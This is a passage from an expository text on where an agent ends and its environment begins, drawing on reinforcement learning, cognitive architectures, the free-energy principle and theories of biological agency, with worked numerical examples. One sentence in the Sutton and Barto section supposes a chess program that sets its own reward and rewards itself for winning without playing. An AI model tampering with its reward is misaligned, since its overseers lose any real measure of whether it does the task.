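One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a quick program reads an address in 0.1 seconds and gets 80 per cent right, and a careful one takes 0.5 seconds and gets 98 per cent right. If a letter arrives every 0.2 seconds, the quick program is better, because the careful one never finishes in time. If half the letters must be sorted within 0.2 seconds and half within 0.7, and the machine can't tell which is which, the quick program sorts 80 per cent correctly and the careful one 49 per cent. Running the quick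 program first, and replacing its answer if the careful one finishes in time, raises the figure to 89 per cent. A designer who knows the machine and the flow of mail can therefore compare programs before building anything.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this definition into a method for psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Researchers first describe the problem that a mental ability solves. They then propose which operations the mind can use and how much time or effort each one takes. Next, they work out the best way to use those operations and compare the result with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions about the mind or its surroundings and try again.

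These theories try to explain biases such as anchoring, the tendency to start an estimate from an initial number and stay too close to it. Suppose someone starts 16 units from the right answer and each mental adjustment halves the remaining error. The first four adjustments remove 8, 4, 2 and 1 units. If the effort of an adjustment is worthwhile only when it removes more than 1.5 units of error, the person should make three adjustments and accept an error of 2. If it must remove more than 3 units, they should stop after two and accept an error of 4. The bias is then a sensible way to save effort, and it should grow when time becomes more valuable.

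The same example shows why critics worry that researchers can choose the costs to fit any behaviour. A cost between 4 and 8 units makes it optimal to stop after one adjustment, and a cost between 1 and 2 makes it optimal to stop after three. A researcher who has seen only people's final estimates can therefore pick a cost that makes those estimates look rational, or change the list of available operations if no cost works.

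Researchers can meet the objection by setting the penalties for time and error before they look at the behaviour, or by changing those penalties and predicting how the behaviour will change. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues took the second approach in experiments published in 2018, varying the two penalties separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for mistakes was higher. This rules out the idea that the bias is fixed. It is weaker evidence that people balance time and accuracy in the best possible way, since anyone who tries harder when more is at stake would show the same pattern.

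Bounded optimality defines the best program in the same way for designers and psychologists, but they start with different information. Russell and Subramanian's designer knows the machine and has to find the program, whereas a psychologist observes the program's behaviour and has to infer the machine. A designer can also choose an optimal program, but evolution and experience may have left people well short of the best use of their brains. Bounded optimality therefore provides a framework for both aims, but using it to explain intelligence requires evidence about the brain's actual limits that the framework can't provide.

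### Soar and ACT-R

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support many different abilities, as a computer's hardware supports many programs. The two best known are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed from his earlier theories of memory. Both use if–then rules to store knowledge of how to act, and these rules respond to the contents of a short-term working memory.

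In Soar, many rules can apply at once to propose and compare possible actions, and the system then picks one. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a separate problem to solve, then stores the solution as a new rule so that the same deadlock doesn't recur. ACT-R applies only one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds, and has separate modules for vision, movement and memory, each of which passes on one item at a time. These restrictions make ACT-R less powerful, but they let researchers predict how long a person will take over each step of a task.

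ACT-R also has equations for memory. In the simplest one, each past use of a fact adds to a total, and the time it takes to recall the fact is inversely proportional to that total. The amount each use adds is 1 divided by the square root of the number of seconds since that use. A fact that someone used once, 100 seconds ago, has a total of 0.1. Another use 25 seconds ago adds 0.2, so the person should recall the fact three times as fast, which psychologists can test by timing recall.

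Researchers judged ACT-R mainly by how well it matched people's response times and errors, and later their brain activity. Soar's developers cared more about whether it could do difficult tasks. One Soar system, TacAir-Soar, flew hundreds of simulated missions in a large American military exercise in 1997. But Newell also presented Soar as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition in 1990, and Anderson's group also used their theory to build tutoring software for schools. The tutors compare a student's steps with a model of how students solve the problem, so their usefulness depends partly on whether that model is right.

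The memory equation is a good test of whether the two systems share more than a general plan. Nate Derbinsky and Laird reported in 2013 that a Soar robot exploring a building accumulated so much information that it slowed down. They used a version of ACT-R's equation to choose which items to drop, from among those the robot could reconstruct from long-term memory, and the robot kept working at a useful speed. Forgetting was therefore useful to the robot, although it looks like a human weakness that a builder would leave out, like the oversights in the model of four-in-a-row.

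Anderson and Lael Schooler had already suggested why this might work. In 1991 they found that the longer a word had been absent from *The New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that this chance declined much as human memory does. Forgetting as people do may therefore be a good policy for anything with limited memory in a world where recent information tends to be needed again. If so, the concept explains human forgetting and improves a machine for the same reason.

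In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a leading developer of ACT-R, proposed a "standard model of the mind" that described what their architectures had in common. It includes a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a cognitive cycle of about 50 milliseconds. The agreement counts against the strong form of the separation thesis, but it covers only the broad organisation of a mind. It also does not show that builders need this organisation, since the large language models that now lead AI came from a different line of work.

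### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much broader theory. His *free-energy principle* holds that anything that persists as a distinct system behaves as if it were minimising one quantity, its *variational free energy*. He applies it to cells, brains and, in principle, machines. Later versions define the system by a *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary between its inside and its surroundings.

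The calculation starts with a model of how hidden causes, s, produce observations, o. The system also has a current belief about the causes, which is a probability q(s) for each of them. Free energy has two parts:

F = D[q(s), p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first part, D, measures how far the current belief is from the one that the model and the observation jointly support. It is zero when the two beliefs match. The second part, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. The theory uses the sum of the two, the free energy, because the system can calculate it from its beliefs and its model, while calculating either part separately is often impractical.

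Suppose a woman comes home believing there is an 80 per cent chance that the heating is on. Her model gives a 10 per cent chance of feeling cold if it is on and 90 per cent if it is off, so the overall chance of feeling cold is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. She feels cold, and the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If she keeps her original belief about the heating, D adds 0.52 and F is 1.86. If she lowers her estimate that the heating is on to 31 per cent, as the model implies, D falls to zero and F to 1.35. She can reduce F further only by changing what she feels. Once she turns up the heating and feels warm, the surprise is −ln 0.74, and F can fall to 0.30.

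*Active inference* applies this idea to both perception and action. Perception reduces the first part of free energy by improving beliefs, and action reduces the second by bringing about expected observations. There is no separate reward, because the model represents the woman's preference for warmth as an expectation of being warm. For planning, active inference uses a related quantity that also favours actions likely to reduce uncertainty. In *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (2021), Noor Sajid and colleagues compared an active inference agent with reinforcement learning agents in a small simulated grid, and showed that it explored purposefully even without a reward. The agent is a working system, but the grid is far simpler than the practical problems on which TD learning has succeeded.

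Engineers train variational autoencoders, a widely used type of neural network, by minimising free energy. But the mathematics came from statistics and physics, and machine-learning researchers were using it before Friston proposed his principle. Their success shows that free energy is a good tool for fitting models to data, but it gives little reason to believe that brains or cells minimise free energy.

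Critics charge that the free energy principle rules out no behaviour. Suppose a woman leaves the heating off and sits in the cold. A defender can say that her model must have given a high probability to feeling cold, so she still minimised her free energy. A theorist can find expectations that would justify almost anything a system does. In resource-rational analysis, assumptions about the time and effort that thinking takes play the same part, but researchers can at least change the penalty for taking longer and see what happens. They cannot test an expectation this way if they inferred it from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

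Friston accepts that the free-energy principle cannot be falsified. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to derive a particular object's equations of motion only once someone specifies the forces on it. On this view, experiments test specific models built with the principle, such as a proposal about how a particular circuit updates its beliefs. Takuya Isomura, Friston and two colleagues reported a test of this kind in 2023. They grew networks of rat neurons on electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that mixed two hidden signals. After fitting a free-energy model to the neurons' early responses, they predicted fairly accurately how the connections would change as the neurons learned to separate the signals.

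The reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the claim to have one theory of brains and machines. Physicists accepted the principle of least action because it gave them exact predictions about an enormous range of objects. Researchers will have to show that free-energy models work one system at a time, and an engineer has no reason to prefer these models until they outperform the alternatives. If their predictions had failed, Isomura and colleagues would have had to change their model of the neurons but could have kept the free-energy principle.

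## How designers draw the boundary, and what changes when it moves

Friston looks for a system's boundary in the statistics of the world, while engineers who build reinforcement learning systems usually decide where the agent stops. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from their classic textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. They write that the boundary represents "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

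### The limit of absolute control

By this rule, most of a robot is part of the agent's environment. A program can send any voltage to a motor, but how far the arm moves also depends on the load and on wear in the joints. Sutton and Barto therefore put a robot's motors, joints and sensors outside the agent, as they do the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal. In their example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans, the agent only decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The battery is part of the environment, and so are the programs that steer the robot and move its arm.

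The environment stays outside the boundary even if the agent knows exactly how it responds. The agent may still have a hard problem, just as someone may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The rule also puts the reward outside the agent, even when a circuit inside the robot calculates it. Sutton and Barto justify this by arguing that the reward defines the task. A chess program that could set its own reward could give itself the reward for winning without playing. This is a good reason for a designer, but it doesn't help explain an animal, whose reward signals come from its own brain. Calling those signals external means only that the part of the brain that chooses actions can't control them. A neuroscientist still has to find that part and work out how the rest of the brain produces the reward.

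Nor does the rule pick out a single line, because designers must first choose which decisions they want the agent to learn. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that runs a vat of bacteria by setting target temperatures and stirring rates, which simpler controllers then try to reach. For a robot arm that has to move quickly and smoothly, they instead let the agent set the voltage of each motor. One robot can even contain several agents, with the decisions of one forming part of the situation that another faces. They also ask their readers where the line should go for driving a car:

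| The agent's actions | What the environment then includes |
|---|---|
| Choices of where to go | The skill of driving, the body, the car and the road |
| Turning forces at the tyres | The road and other traffic |
| Movements of the wheel and pedals | The car, the road and other traffic |
| Muscle twitches | The limbs, the car, the road and other traffic |

Sutton and Barto ask in an exercise whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these lines. A strict reading of their rule favours the muscle twitches, since a foot can slip off a pedal. But an engineer who wants a route planner gains nothing by making it learn to move a leg. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. The system's purpose therefore largely determines where the boundary goes, and the rule mainly stops designers from crediting the agent with control it doesn't have.

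Moving the boundary can also change how long a step lasts, and with it the meaning of the discount factor. Suppose a driving program acts ten times a second and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A route planner that makes one decision every ten seconds covers 100 of those steps at a time. To value delayed rewards the same way, it needs a discount factor of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. With 0.99 per decision, it would give distant rewards far more weight than the original program did.

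### Where the line is exact and where it is approximate

For some agents, software enforces the boundary. A program that plays an Atari game receives an image of the screen and returns a joystick move, and normally nothing else passes between the program and the game. The game cannot rewrite the program's code or wear out the processor it runs on, so the standard model describes the situation almost perfectly.

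The model is also useful for designing a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers can treat the bumper signal as an observation and the speeds of the two wheels as actions, and look for a rule that makes the robot cover the floor. In this case the boundary is approximate, because the computer running the rule shares a battery with the wheels and a room with the furniture. A hard collision could damage the computer's memory, but the model cannot represent an observation that breaks the function meant to respond to it.

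The standard model can describe an agent that learns, although people often object that it treats the agent as fixed while everything around it changes. If the agent is a function of the whole history, one unchanging function can describe a program that behaves differently after a thousand games than after ten. The function can't describe changes that bypass the interface, such as a technician editing the code or a memory chip failing.

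The assumption of a fixed agent causes more trouble when designers apply it to people. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The usual methods assume that those goals stay the same. A program that inferred a child's goals at seven might attribute the same goals to the adult. Letting the goals change freely at every step wouldn't help, because any behaviour would then fit some sequence of goals. The method needs a realistic limit on how fast goals can change, and that limit has to come from knowledge of people.

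The model can also lead engineers to think of the agent as the decision rule and put too little effort into the sensors and motors, which can fail in ways the rule was never meant to handle. A robot that used the model to understand itself could make a similar mistake. Suppose its left motor responds late, so it drifts to one side. If the robot assumes its commands always take effect as intended, it can only explain the drift by something outside itself, such as a sloping floor. This hypothetical example shows how a boundary drawn for designers' convenience could become a false belief in the machine.

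### One learner, two guarantees

Designers can draw the boundary between agent and environment in more than one place, even for a program that plays Atari games. Such programs commonly shrink the screen image before processing it further. Engineers can count this step as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the program will run the same way. But the value function is defined on small images if the environment does the shrinking, and on full images if the agent does. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this difference causes problems for theories meant to guarantee how well a learner will do.

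His smallest example lasts a single step. The learner is in context A or B with equal probability, and its only action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. It predicts rewards by choosing from a set of candidate functions, but the set contains only one, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. The learner therefore treats A and B as the same, either because the environment never revealed the difference or because the agent ignored it.

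If the merging is part of the environment, there is only one context, and its reward is 1 or 0 at random. The correct prediction of the average reward is 0.5, so the learner's function is exactly right. If the merging is part of the agent, the correct predictions are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the learner's function is wrong for both.

A standard guarantee for this kind of learner has the form

guaranteed value = v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

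Here v* is the value of the best policy, which is 0.5 because the only action earns 0.5 on average. C measures how thoroughly the data cover the possible actions, and with one action it is 1. The error ε comes from limited data or imperfect fitting, and is 0 in the example. The remaining term, ε′, is the average squared difference between the correct predictions and the best function available to the learner.

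When the merging is in the environment, ε′ is 0 and the guaranteed value is 0.5. When the merging is in the agent, ε′ is ½ × (1 − 0.5)² + ½ × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The guaranteed value is then 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward is never below 0.

| | Environment merges the contexts | Agent merges the contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Average squared error against actual rewards | 0.25 | 0.25 |
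| Average squared error against correct predictions | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value the learner actually earns | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second and last rows hold everything the learner can measure, and they don't change. The learner loses nothing by merging the contexts, since it has no choice of action. Jiang offers the example only to show that the standard theory gives two answers about one situation. Refining the bound wouldn't remove the problem, because any guarantee that subtracts something for ε′ will fall below 0.5 when the merging is attributed to the agent.

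### What depends on the boundary

Jiang lists the quantities that can change when the boundary between agent and environment moves. They include the best policy, its return, and the value functions V and Q for both that policy and a given one. The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting point does not change. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns, without deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins. Many learning algorithms also behave the same way, as long as the set of functions they choose from stays the same.

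The boundary determines what a policy can respond to, so it affects which policy is best. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a player chooses one of two corridors and then opens one of two doors. The prize is behind the left door 90 per cent of the time after the first corridor and 60 per cent of the time after the second. A player who can't see the prize should take the first corridor and open the left door, which wins 90 per cent of the time. If the state includes the prize's location, the best policy always wins, whichever corridor the player takes.

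This becomes a practical problem when one program learns by copying another. An expert that can see the prize might always use the second corridor. A learner that copies this choice without seeing the prize will win at most 60 per cent of the time. Telling the learner how well each demonstration turned out wouldn't help, because the expert always wins. Jiang warns that something similar can happen when engineers train a neural network to imitate a search program that saves and restores the game computer's memory. That memory includes the game's random number generator, so the search program can in effect see what will happen next, while the network sees only the screen.

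The *Bellman error*, which many algorithms are designed to reduce, also depends on the boundary. It is the gap between the value a function assigns to a state and action and the value implied by the expected reward and the next state. In the example with two contexts, the learner's Bellman error is 0 if the environment merges the contexts and has a magnitude of 0.5 in each context if the agent merges them. Sutton and Barto had used carefully constructed examples to show that no amount of ordinary data is enough to determine the Bellman error of a single function. Jiang considers their result obvious once one sees that the error depends on where someone draws the boundary.

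If experimenters could return to the same state twice, they could measure the error, but they would first have to decide what counts as the same state. Restoring the whole memory of a simulated game would bring back context A, with its reward of 1, every time. Recreating only what the learner saw would sometimes bring back A and sometimes B.

For the same reason, nobody can check from ordinary data whether a learner's set of functions includes the correct one, as the usual theory assumes it does. Suppose there are so many contexts that none appears twice, and the rewards look like coin tosses. The rewards may really be random, which would make 0.5 the correct prediction, or each context may have a fixed reward of 1 or 0, which would make 0.5 always wrong. Jiang proves that if there are enough possible contexts, no method can reliably distinguish these cases using a finite sample.

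### Guarantees that survive a move

Jiang solves this by stating assumptions only in terms of quantities that stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn. He allows averages over the situations that the learner's possible policies would produce, but not the expected reward in a particular state. For the one-step problem, he requires the learner's set to contain a function whose average prediction equals the average reward under each of those policies. The function must also be identifiable by squared error, meaning that any other function in the set has a higher squared error on the data, by exactly the average squared difference between the two functions.

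The function that always predicts 0.5 meets both conditions in the original example, so the learner gets a guarantee of 0.5 under either description. Jiang shows why he needs the condition about squared error. Suppose both contexts always give a reward of 0.5, and the learner can either predict 1 in A and 0 in B or predict 0.6 in both. The first option is right on average but has a squared error of 0.25. The second is wrong on average but has a squared error of 0.01, so the learner picks it.

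He extends the method to *fitted Q-iteration*, an algorithm for tasks with many steps that repeatedly fits new values to the reward plus the discounted best value from the previous round. Later related methods include the network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. The new guarantee is limited to comparing the learner with the policy derived from the best function in the learner's own set, rather than with an ideal policy that might use information the learner never had. For an engineer, the comparison within the set is often more useful.

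Jiang doesn't want researchers to give up theories that depend on the boundary. Those theories make stronger assumptions, which make the mathematics easier, and his own assumptions, though testable in principle, would take a lot of work to check for every function and policy. He aimed to show that a theory that doesn't depend on the boundary is possible.

He also describes an extreme choice of boundary that removes chance from the environment. All the dice rolls a game will ever need are made before it starts, and the results are hidden in the first state, so every later event follows with certainty. Some algorithms avoid several difficulties but work only in predictable environments. Drawing the boundary this way would not let engineers use them everywhere, because the algorithms would fail by trying to learn the values of an agent that had seen all the rolls in advance.

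A designer, then, can choose the boundary mostly for convenience, because what matters in the end is how well the policy performs. The choice matters more to someone who uses values to explain behaviour. The dispute about dopamine, for example, was partly about which states to attribute to a mouse. But neuroscientists, unlike Jiang's learner, can look inside the animal to find out which information reaches the cells that learn, and so where the merging happens.

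### Other learners on the far side

The environment often contains other agents. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway. A robot that goes ahead earns 1 if the other gives way and loses 1 if they collide, while waiting earns 0. If the other robot gives way 90 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the other robot later learns to give way only 40 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so waiting is better. The doorway and the rules are the same, but the environment has changed for the first robot because it includes the other robot's behaviour.

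Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes such learning partners as making the boundary move. Strictly, the same actions and observations still cross the boundary, but the behaviour on the other side changes. The example still shows that whether an environment is stable depends on where the designer draws the boundary. If the designer treated both robots as one agent, the doorway would be a stable environment.

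Malenfant asks how long a robot can rely on what it has learned while its partners keep changing. He looks for patterns that most successful attempts share, such as finding a key before opening a door. If a pattern appears in a fraction c of successes, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then

new fraction ≥ c − d ÷ p

where d is the most that the partners' learning has changed the probability of any set of outcomes. Suppose c is 0.95 and d is 0.05. If half of all attempts succeed, the pattern must still appear in at least 85 per cent of successes. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the guarantee falls to 45 per cent. Slower partners make a pattern last longer, and halving their learning rate roughly doubles the time for which Malenfant can guarantee it. These results assume that partners change only between attempts and never during one.

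Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control and understanding. A beginner at the keyboard chooses each keystroke and watches what appears, but with practice can choose whole words. Relaxing Sutton and Barto's requirement of absolute control would let their rule count the word as an action, because a practised typist can produce it almost at will.

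### Swapping the two sides

The formal definitions don't even settle which side of the boundary is the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) keep the standard model's definitions of agent and environment, but require at least two possible observations as well as two actions. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations then turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

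A thermostat receives the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off. The thermostat is usually described as the agent, but the mathematics would work equally well with the room as the agent, because the room also receives a signal, the state of the heater, and responds with another, the temperature. The definitions don't refer to a goal, a body or a designer, so they give no reason to choose the thermostat over the room.

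Abel and colleagues use the symmetry to connect two properties. *Empowerment* is an agent's capacity to influence what it will observe. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one, because it can bring about more outcomes. *Plasticity* is an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes. To measure influence, they build on a quantity called directed information:

I(A → O) = sum over rounds i of I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

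Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They also show that the effect of actions on observations and the effect of observations on actions share a limit. If an agent and its environment exchange ten rounds of yes-or-no signals, the two sequences can share at most ten bits of information. If seven of those bits reflect the effect of actions on observations, at most three can reflect the reverse effect.

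Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This rules out a machine that ignores its inputs. But their theorem implies that whenever one side passes the test, the other does too, so if the thermostat is an agent, the room is also one. The test may identify pairs of systems that interact in the right way, but we need another criterion to decide which member of the pair to call the agent. Designers rarely notice this because they know which side they are building. Someone studying an unfamiliar natural system doesn't have that information, and the answer may depend on choices the observer has already made.

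### A theory of environments without agents

Although the mathematics treats the agent and the environment alike, researchers have not. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent. The standard environment is the *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. It has many variants, including ones where the agent sees only part of the state. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which researchers might name if asked for an equally general model of an agent, is just one way an agent could work.

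The standard model's definition of an agent doesn't answer this complaint, because it covers every possible agent, however organised. The Markov decision process is useful because it makes an assumption researchers can exploit. That assumption implies, for example, that at least one best policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that without comparable assumptions about agents, researchers struggle even to say precisely how an agent that plans with a model of the world differs from one that doesn't. They want to build on work such as Russell and Subramanian's, which accounted for the limits of the agent's own computer.

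They call this neglect of agents the "environment spotlight". They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. That suits a board game but not the robot at the doorway, whose best action changes whenever its partner learns something. Finally, they object to the idea that rewards can express every goal. Recent analysis shows that this requires a person's preferences to satisfy five conditions, including that the person can compare any two outcomes. Someone may have no definite preference between more happiness and more justice without being indifferent between them. A designer can settle the matter by assigning numbers to the outcomes, but a psychologist who did so would misdescribe the person.

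Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan nevertheless believe that reinforcement learning could become a general science of intelligent agents, drawing on psychology and biology as well as AI. They therefore argue for a better shared framework and against the strong form of the separation thesis. Their case depends on whether there are general laws of agents to discover, a question they leave open.

### State as something agents make

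A Markov decision process gives the agent a state that contains everything relevant. Real agents rarely have such a state, so engineers usually train a neural network to build a summary of the past inside the agent. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this overlooks the option of rearranging the world to make it easier to act in. A cook might set out ingredients in the order of the recipe. Skilled players of the falling-block game *Tetris* rotate the blocks on the screen more than they need to, although they could imagine the rotations instead. The useful state is then partly in the player and partly on the screen, and creating it is part of playing well.

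Harutyunyan and colleagues claim that maximising reward is not enough to produce this kind of behaviour. They accept that tidying a workspace can eventually lead to more reward. But the benefit is late and indirect, and when the state is incomplete, the usual learning equations treat the missing information as noise. An agent might therefore discover the value of tidying only by luck. They propose a further principle, *coherence*, a drive towards a good fit between agent and environment.

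To express it in mathematics, they start from a common formula in which the value of an action is the product of features φ, which describe how the environment appears, and weights w, which belong to the agent. They replace the ordinary numbers with complex numbers, each of which has a size and an angle. The product becomes

value = |w| |φ| (cos θ + i sin θ)

where θ is the difference between the two angles. The part with the cosine is the familiar value, and the part with i represents confusion that the agent has yet to resolve. If the sizes are 2 and 3 and the angles match, the value is 6 with no confusion. At a difference of 60 degrees, the value falls to 3 and the confusion is about 5.2. An agent can therefore raise the value by improving the match, either by changing its weights or by changing how the environment appears to it.

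In this scheme, the boundary falls between two quantities that are multiplied together. Harutyunyan and colleagues say its position is flexible, since the features could be anything from raw observations to a state the agent has fully worked out. They see this as an advantage because a note on paper and a memory in the head can then contribute to the same fit.

The argument about reward is not conclusive. A full record of past actions and observations is always a sufficient state, so in principle an agent that maximised reward over such records would take notes and tidy its desk whenever doing so increased its reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues have identified a difficulty in learning to do this, which other methods might overcome. The use of complex numbers also needs a defence, because a network can represent each one as a pair of real numbers and perform the same calculations. Harutyunyan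 and colleagues leave the algorithms to later work. A fair test would give two learners the same memory and the same tasks, add the drive for coherence to only one, and see which learns sooner to put its surroundings in order.

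## Whether real systems have a boundary of their own

A designer can decide where an agent ends by asking which boundary makes the system easiest to build. Nobody built bacteria, so a biologist needs a different kind of answer. A bacterium may make its own boundary, scientists may supply one whenever they model it, or a good theory of its behaviour may not need one. Three cases help to compare these answers: a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, and a person using a stick. In the last case, which comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, the stick can count as part of what the person acts and observes with, depending on what they are doing.

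### Organisms that make their own border

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that a genuine agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are physically joined, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to know the time. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must mark themselves off. Others, such as robots, could still have borders that people supply.

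A living cell makes its own boundary. Its reactions produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this into a test for individuals. They count a network of processes as an individual if each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Sugar in the surrounding water feeds a bacterium's reactions but does not depend on them, so it belongs to the environment. A biologist can apply this test without deciding what the bacterium is for.

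An agent must also be the source of its activity, which is surprisingly hard to define. One might look for whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. One might measure statistical influence instead, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore begin with two equations that treat both sides alike:

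dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

The agent's state, S, and its environment's state, E, each change at a rate that depends on both. The relationship is asymmetric because the agent can sometimes change the conditions under which the two affect each other, while the environment typically doesn't. A diver who jumps, for example, exchanges the support of solid ground for free fall.

Finally, an agent must regulate its activity by norms of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food. This counts as a failure because the bacterium's own processes stop without food, whatever an observer thinks of its performance. Barandiaran and colleagues judge several cases by the three conditions:

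| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Follows its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

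A thermostat fails the test because people put its parts together and chose its target temperature, and it would not fall apart if the room stayed cold. Barandiaran and colleagues add that nobody should treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimise. This requirement would exclude most systems that reinforcement learning researchers call agents.

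The blind person's stick is harder to classify. It lasts without the person, so it seems to belong to the environment. But Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the status of tools, and of surroundings that depend on the agent. Beavers, for example, depend on their dam, and the dam decays unless they repair it, so it might belong inside the network if the definition is read literally. The processes in the network can also be habits instead of chemical reactions. A blind person's way of walking may be one such habit, and it cannot continue without the stick.

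Barandiaran and colleagues also conceded that a modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as an ordinary variable within it. They wanted a definition that researchers could apply almost automatically to unlabelled data, but acknowledged that theirs was not yet complete. Work on the general approach continues, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

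A boundary that a system makes for itself would not help a designer much. Water, ions, nutrients and heat all cross a bacterium's membrane, and a designer who knows where the membrane is still can't tell which of these exchanges to treat as observations or actions. A designer who built such an agent also could not freely choose its goals, because its norms would have to come from what it needed to keep itself going.

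### Markov blankets and the knee-jerk reflex

Friston and his colleagues hope to find a system's boundary statistically, by looking for a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as an aid to reasoning about uncertain events. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces how the term's meaning has changed since.

Pearl's version belongs to a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects, or more generally from variables to others whose probabilities depend on them. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for a variable x if

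p(x | B, y) = p(x | B)

for any variables y outside the blanket. In words, once we know the blanket, nothing else in the network improves our estimate of x. The smallest blanket normally consists of the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and its co-parents (the other direct causes of those effects).

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A doctor decides to test a patient's reflexes and taps below the knee with a hammer, which makes nerve cells in the spinal cord fire and the leg jerk. The patient can also decide to move the leg, in which case the brain sends a motor command to the same spinal cells. Somebody else could move the leg by kicking it.

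| Variable | Parents | Children | Co-parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Patient's intention | Firing of spinal cells | Hammer blow |
| Firing of spinal cells | Hammer blow, motor command | Leg movement | Somebody else's kick |

The hammer is in the blanket of the motor command because it is a rival explanation for the firing. Suppose that, given what the patient intends, the chance of a motor command is 20 per cent. The hammer falls half the time, and the spinal cells fire if either signal arrives, so they fire 60 per cent of the time. Learning that they fired raises the chance that there was a command to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33 per cent. If we then learn that the hammer fell, the chance drops back to 20 per cent, and if we learn that it didn't, the chance rises to 100 per cent. Once we know whether the hammer fell, also knowing the doctor's intention doesn't change the chance of a command.

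This is what a statistician needs, but it gives a strange boundary for a patient. Friston's method starts with a set of internal variables, finds their blanket, and calls everything else external. It then divides the blanket into *sensory* states, which external states influence, and *active* states, which are the rest. If the motor command is internal, the doctor's hammer becomes one of the patient's sensory states. Starting from the spinal cells instead doesn't help, because the blanket then includes a stranger's kick.

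Adding detail to the network moves the boundary without settling where it belongs. The simple network leaves out that the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. If the modeller adds the muscle's signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and the boundary moves back inside the patient's body. Adding further variables would move it again, for example to the chemicals at the nearest junction between nerve cells. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that statistical independence is relative to a model, so we can't use it to locate a boundary without some prior reason to prefer one model to another.

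### A border or a contour line

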